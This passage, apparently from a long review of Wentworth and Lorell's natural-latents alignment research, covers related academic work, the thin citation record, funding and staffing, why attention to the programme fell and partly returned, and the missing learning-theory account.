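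The contributors who tightened Lorell's Lean result and extended it to more observables relied heavily on language models. One of them said they had used a great many tokens, but not much of their own time, on the problem. Another reader had been running models on the same theorem mainly to use up a weekly usage allowance. The rush of contributions in August 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of human interest than it would have been five years earlier.

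### Similar ideas from elsewhere

Researchers in other fields had long been asking related questions. Lang, Jenner and Chan saw a close resemblance between this work and the deterministic information bottleneck, a method for finding the lowest-entropy summary of one variable that still predicts another. If two variables have an exact natural latent, that latent is the best perfectly predictive summary of either one. The method also produces a summary when no natural latent exists, but the result may depend on which variable it starts from. For a coin flip and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, each variable is its own best summary, so the two summaries differ 10% of the time.

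Another related approach is partial information decomposition, which divides the information two sources carry about a target into a part that both carry, parts that only one carries, and a part that appears only when the sources are combined. In the hallway with two switches, everything the switches reveal about the lamp is of the last kind. Researchers proposed several properties that a measure of the shared part should have, then proved that no measure can have them all. Wentworth told Lang, Jenner and Chan that this approach wasn't useful to him because it concerns small systems, and he expected a good definition of redundancy only for large ones. His later definition works with just two observables, though each can be as large as a chunk of gas.

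Statisticians call a latent identifiable if the data leave only one possibility for it, apart from harmless relabelling. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish between getting the same representation from repeated training runs and getting one that matches an unobserved ground truth. Their definitions allow for some error, as the definition of natural latents does. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires (2026) treats finding concepts inside a network as a problem of identifying the model that generated the data, and gives a general theorem about when this is possible.

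Identifiability theory could help with discreteness. Suppose a gear is equally likely to be fast or slow and, independently, hot or cold. The sum and difference of speed and temperature are not independent, because the difference must be zero when the sum is at its highest. A learner that prefers independent latents would therefore choose speed and temperature over their sum and difference. A classic result extends this to any independent quantities in linear mixtures, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. If both are normal with the same spread, the sum and difference are also independent, and the learner has no reason to prefer either pair. The argument also depends on speed and temperature being independent and on learners preferring independent latents.

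The Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, groups much of this neighbouring work with Wentworth's. Its *Natural Abstractions* entry lists eight outputs, only one of them by Wentworth and Lorell. Two are about condensation. Another, *Factored space models*, by Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and colleagues, presents a theory of causality that describes the world as a combination of independent factors. The theory allows high-level variables to be exact functions of low-level ones, which ordinary causal diagrams handle badly. Lang and Eisenstat are among the paper's six authors, but it continues Garrabrant's earlier work on factored sets.

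Fernando Rosas, who has a talk and a paper on the list, derives levels of description from symmetry instead of redundancy. Suppose molecules hop at random between two halves of a box, all at the same rate. Swapping any two doesn't change how the system behaves, so one can predict how many will be on the left from how many are there now, without tracking individual molecules.

Forum readers also regularly cite academic findings as evidence for the hypothesis. *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, which one reader described as among the strongest evidence yet, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions in vision networks and found that networks with different designs and training goals share a common set of them. Another reader, who said they hadn't been following the research on natural abstractions, pointed to a study in which AI models trained on different datasets represented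 small molecules in very similar ways. The molecular result is interesting because the forces between atoms don't follow human categories, although people still chose which molecules to include. Like the other comparisons of networks, neither study measured mediation or redundancy.

### The academic record

No known academic paper uses the translation theorem in a proof or an experiment. The work that uses Wentworth and Lorell's results consists of forum posts and code.

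| Work | Form | Relation to Wentworth's work |
|---|---|---|
| Lang, Jenner and Chan | Forum post with a technical appendix | Proves two of his theorems |
| Millidge | Preprint | Credits his posts but uses none of his theorems |
| *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* | Forum post | Applies the natural latent conditions to a new case |
| Lean contributions, 2026 | Public code | Improve and extend Lorell's theorem |
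| Nelson and colleagues | Peer-reviewed conference paper | Addresses a similar question with its own definitions |
| Squires | Peer-reviewed conference paper | Addresses a similar question with its own definitions |

Citation counts would miss some of the influence. Millidge, for example, thanks Wentworth in the acknowledgements but lists none of his posts in the references.

The neglect is partly mutual. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the first version of *Natural Latents* for the proceedings of ILIAD, an alignment conference, and released the 2025 version as a preprint. The 2025 version has only five references: a philosophy paper by Quine, a textbook on causality, two machine-learning papers and a blog post about merging models. It cites none of the work on common information, which had already dealt with the exact case. Information theorists might have recognized much of the paper, but they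 were unlikely to come across it.

### Money and people

*Natural Latents* acknowledges funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but doesn't state the amounts. Both funds support work on risks from advanced AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund also paid for the 2020 sequence on abstraction.

The Shallow Review's entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions, and it names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. Even ten is small compared with the neighbouring academic fields. One paper on the entry's list, about comparing representations in brains and machines, has 33 authors.

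Wentworth also used to bring in new people by mentoring at MATS. He later stopped, and Jenner gave this as one reason attention to the subject had fallen.

### Why attention fell, and signs of a return

Jenner later looked back on the 2023 breakdown and had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than before. Besides the end of the mentoring, Jenner suggested that Wentworth was writing less about the subject and that other directions had attracted a lot of excitement. These included tests of dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Many people might also have quietly become more pessimistic about natural abstractions, or Jenner's impression might have been wrong.

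The decline made the breakdown less useful than Jenner had hoped. Jenner had meant it partly for junior researchers who were excited about Wentworth's work and, in Jenner's view, overestimated its progress. Jenner still stood by the criticisms but regretted not making the overall disagreement clearer. Jenner and Wentworth had seemed to agree about most things in the comments, but Jenner still found Wentworth's writing about the programme "wildly more optimistic".

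Interest showed some signs of reviving in 2025 and 2026. Eisenstat's theory gave people a second framework to work on, Gillen and Harwood spent months on the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, and new posts worked out the mathematics for normal distributions. One reader wrote in a review that *Natural Latents: The Math* "deserves to be remembered as a LessWrong classic" because it helps with the general problem of connecting very different models of the world. Most of this activity came from a small group, and it grew just as Wentworth and Lorell were shifting their main focus elsewhere.

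### The missing learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician with her own alignment programme based on learning theory, reviewed the 2023 breakdown favourably but thought it should also have criticised research on natural abstractions for engaging too little with computational learning theory. This criticism also applies to natural latents, because the translation theorem starts with two agents that have already finished learning.

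Learning theory might show how much less data a learner needs when it uses a hidden cause. Suppose two sensors each have 1,024 possible readings. A learner that assumes nothing about how they are related has to estimate 1,048,575 probabilities, one for each pair of readings except the last, which follows from the others. If a hidden cause with eight possible values explains the whole relationship, 16,375 probabilities are enough. The data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of probabilities, so a learner that uses the hidden cause needs about 1/64 as much.

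This gives a learner with limited data a reason to use natural latents. Every mediator determines an exact natural latent, so no mediator can have fewer values than the natural latent, and a latent with more values would require estimating more probabilities. But the learner also has to find the latent, which can take far more computation than using it. A learner with very little data might do better with a cruder latent that is easier to estimate. Neural networks don't store tables of probabilities, so the numbers would be different for them.

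A theorem along these lines would have to specify how much data and computation a given kind of learner needs before it reliably settles on the natural latent. It would also have to cover learners that see different samples. Such learners never make exactly the same predictions, which the translation theorem requires them to do.
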